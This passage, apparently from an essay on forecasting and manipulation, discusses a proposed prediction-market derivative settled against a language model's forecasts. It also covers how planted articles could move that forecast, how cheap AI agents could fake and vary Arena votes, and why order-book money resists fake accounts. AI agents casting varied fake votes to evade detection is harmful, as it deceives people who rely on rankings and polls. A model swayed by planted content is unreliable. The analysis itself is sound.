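*Manipulation-Resistant Prediction Market Derivatives with Language Models* proposes a contract that lets traders bet on whether an event is becoming more or less likely. The traders make regular payments to each other based on the gap between the market price and a moving average of a language model's forecasts. If the side holding the price above the forecast has to pay, keeping it 5 points too high on 1,000 contracts could cost up to $50 per payment, depending on the formula. This would fix the weakness of ordinary markets, where a manipulator who has bought shares can wait without paying more. But the manipulator could try to move the model's forecast, for example by planting articles for it to read.

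The same technology makes fake participation cheaper. The $99,000 estimate for reaching first place on Arena was based on 45,000 battles at $2.20 each. If an agent could write a new prompt and cast the vote for 10 cents, the total would fall to $4,500. Agents can also vary their votes and questions, the behavior that was hardest to detect. Surveys face a similar threat, and Free Systems notes that pollsters already struggle to tell AI responses from human ones.

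Markets are somewhat better protected because trading from a fake account still takes money. One person with 50 accounts can make a contract look popular, but they have to risk more money to increase the amount on offer near the current price. A journalist checking a thin market should therefore give more weight to the money in the order book than to the number of traders.
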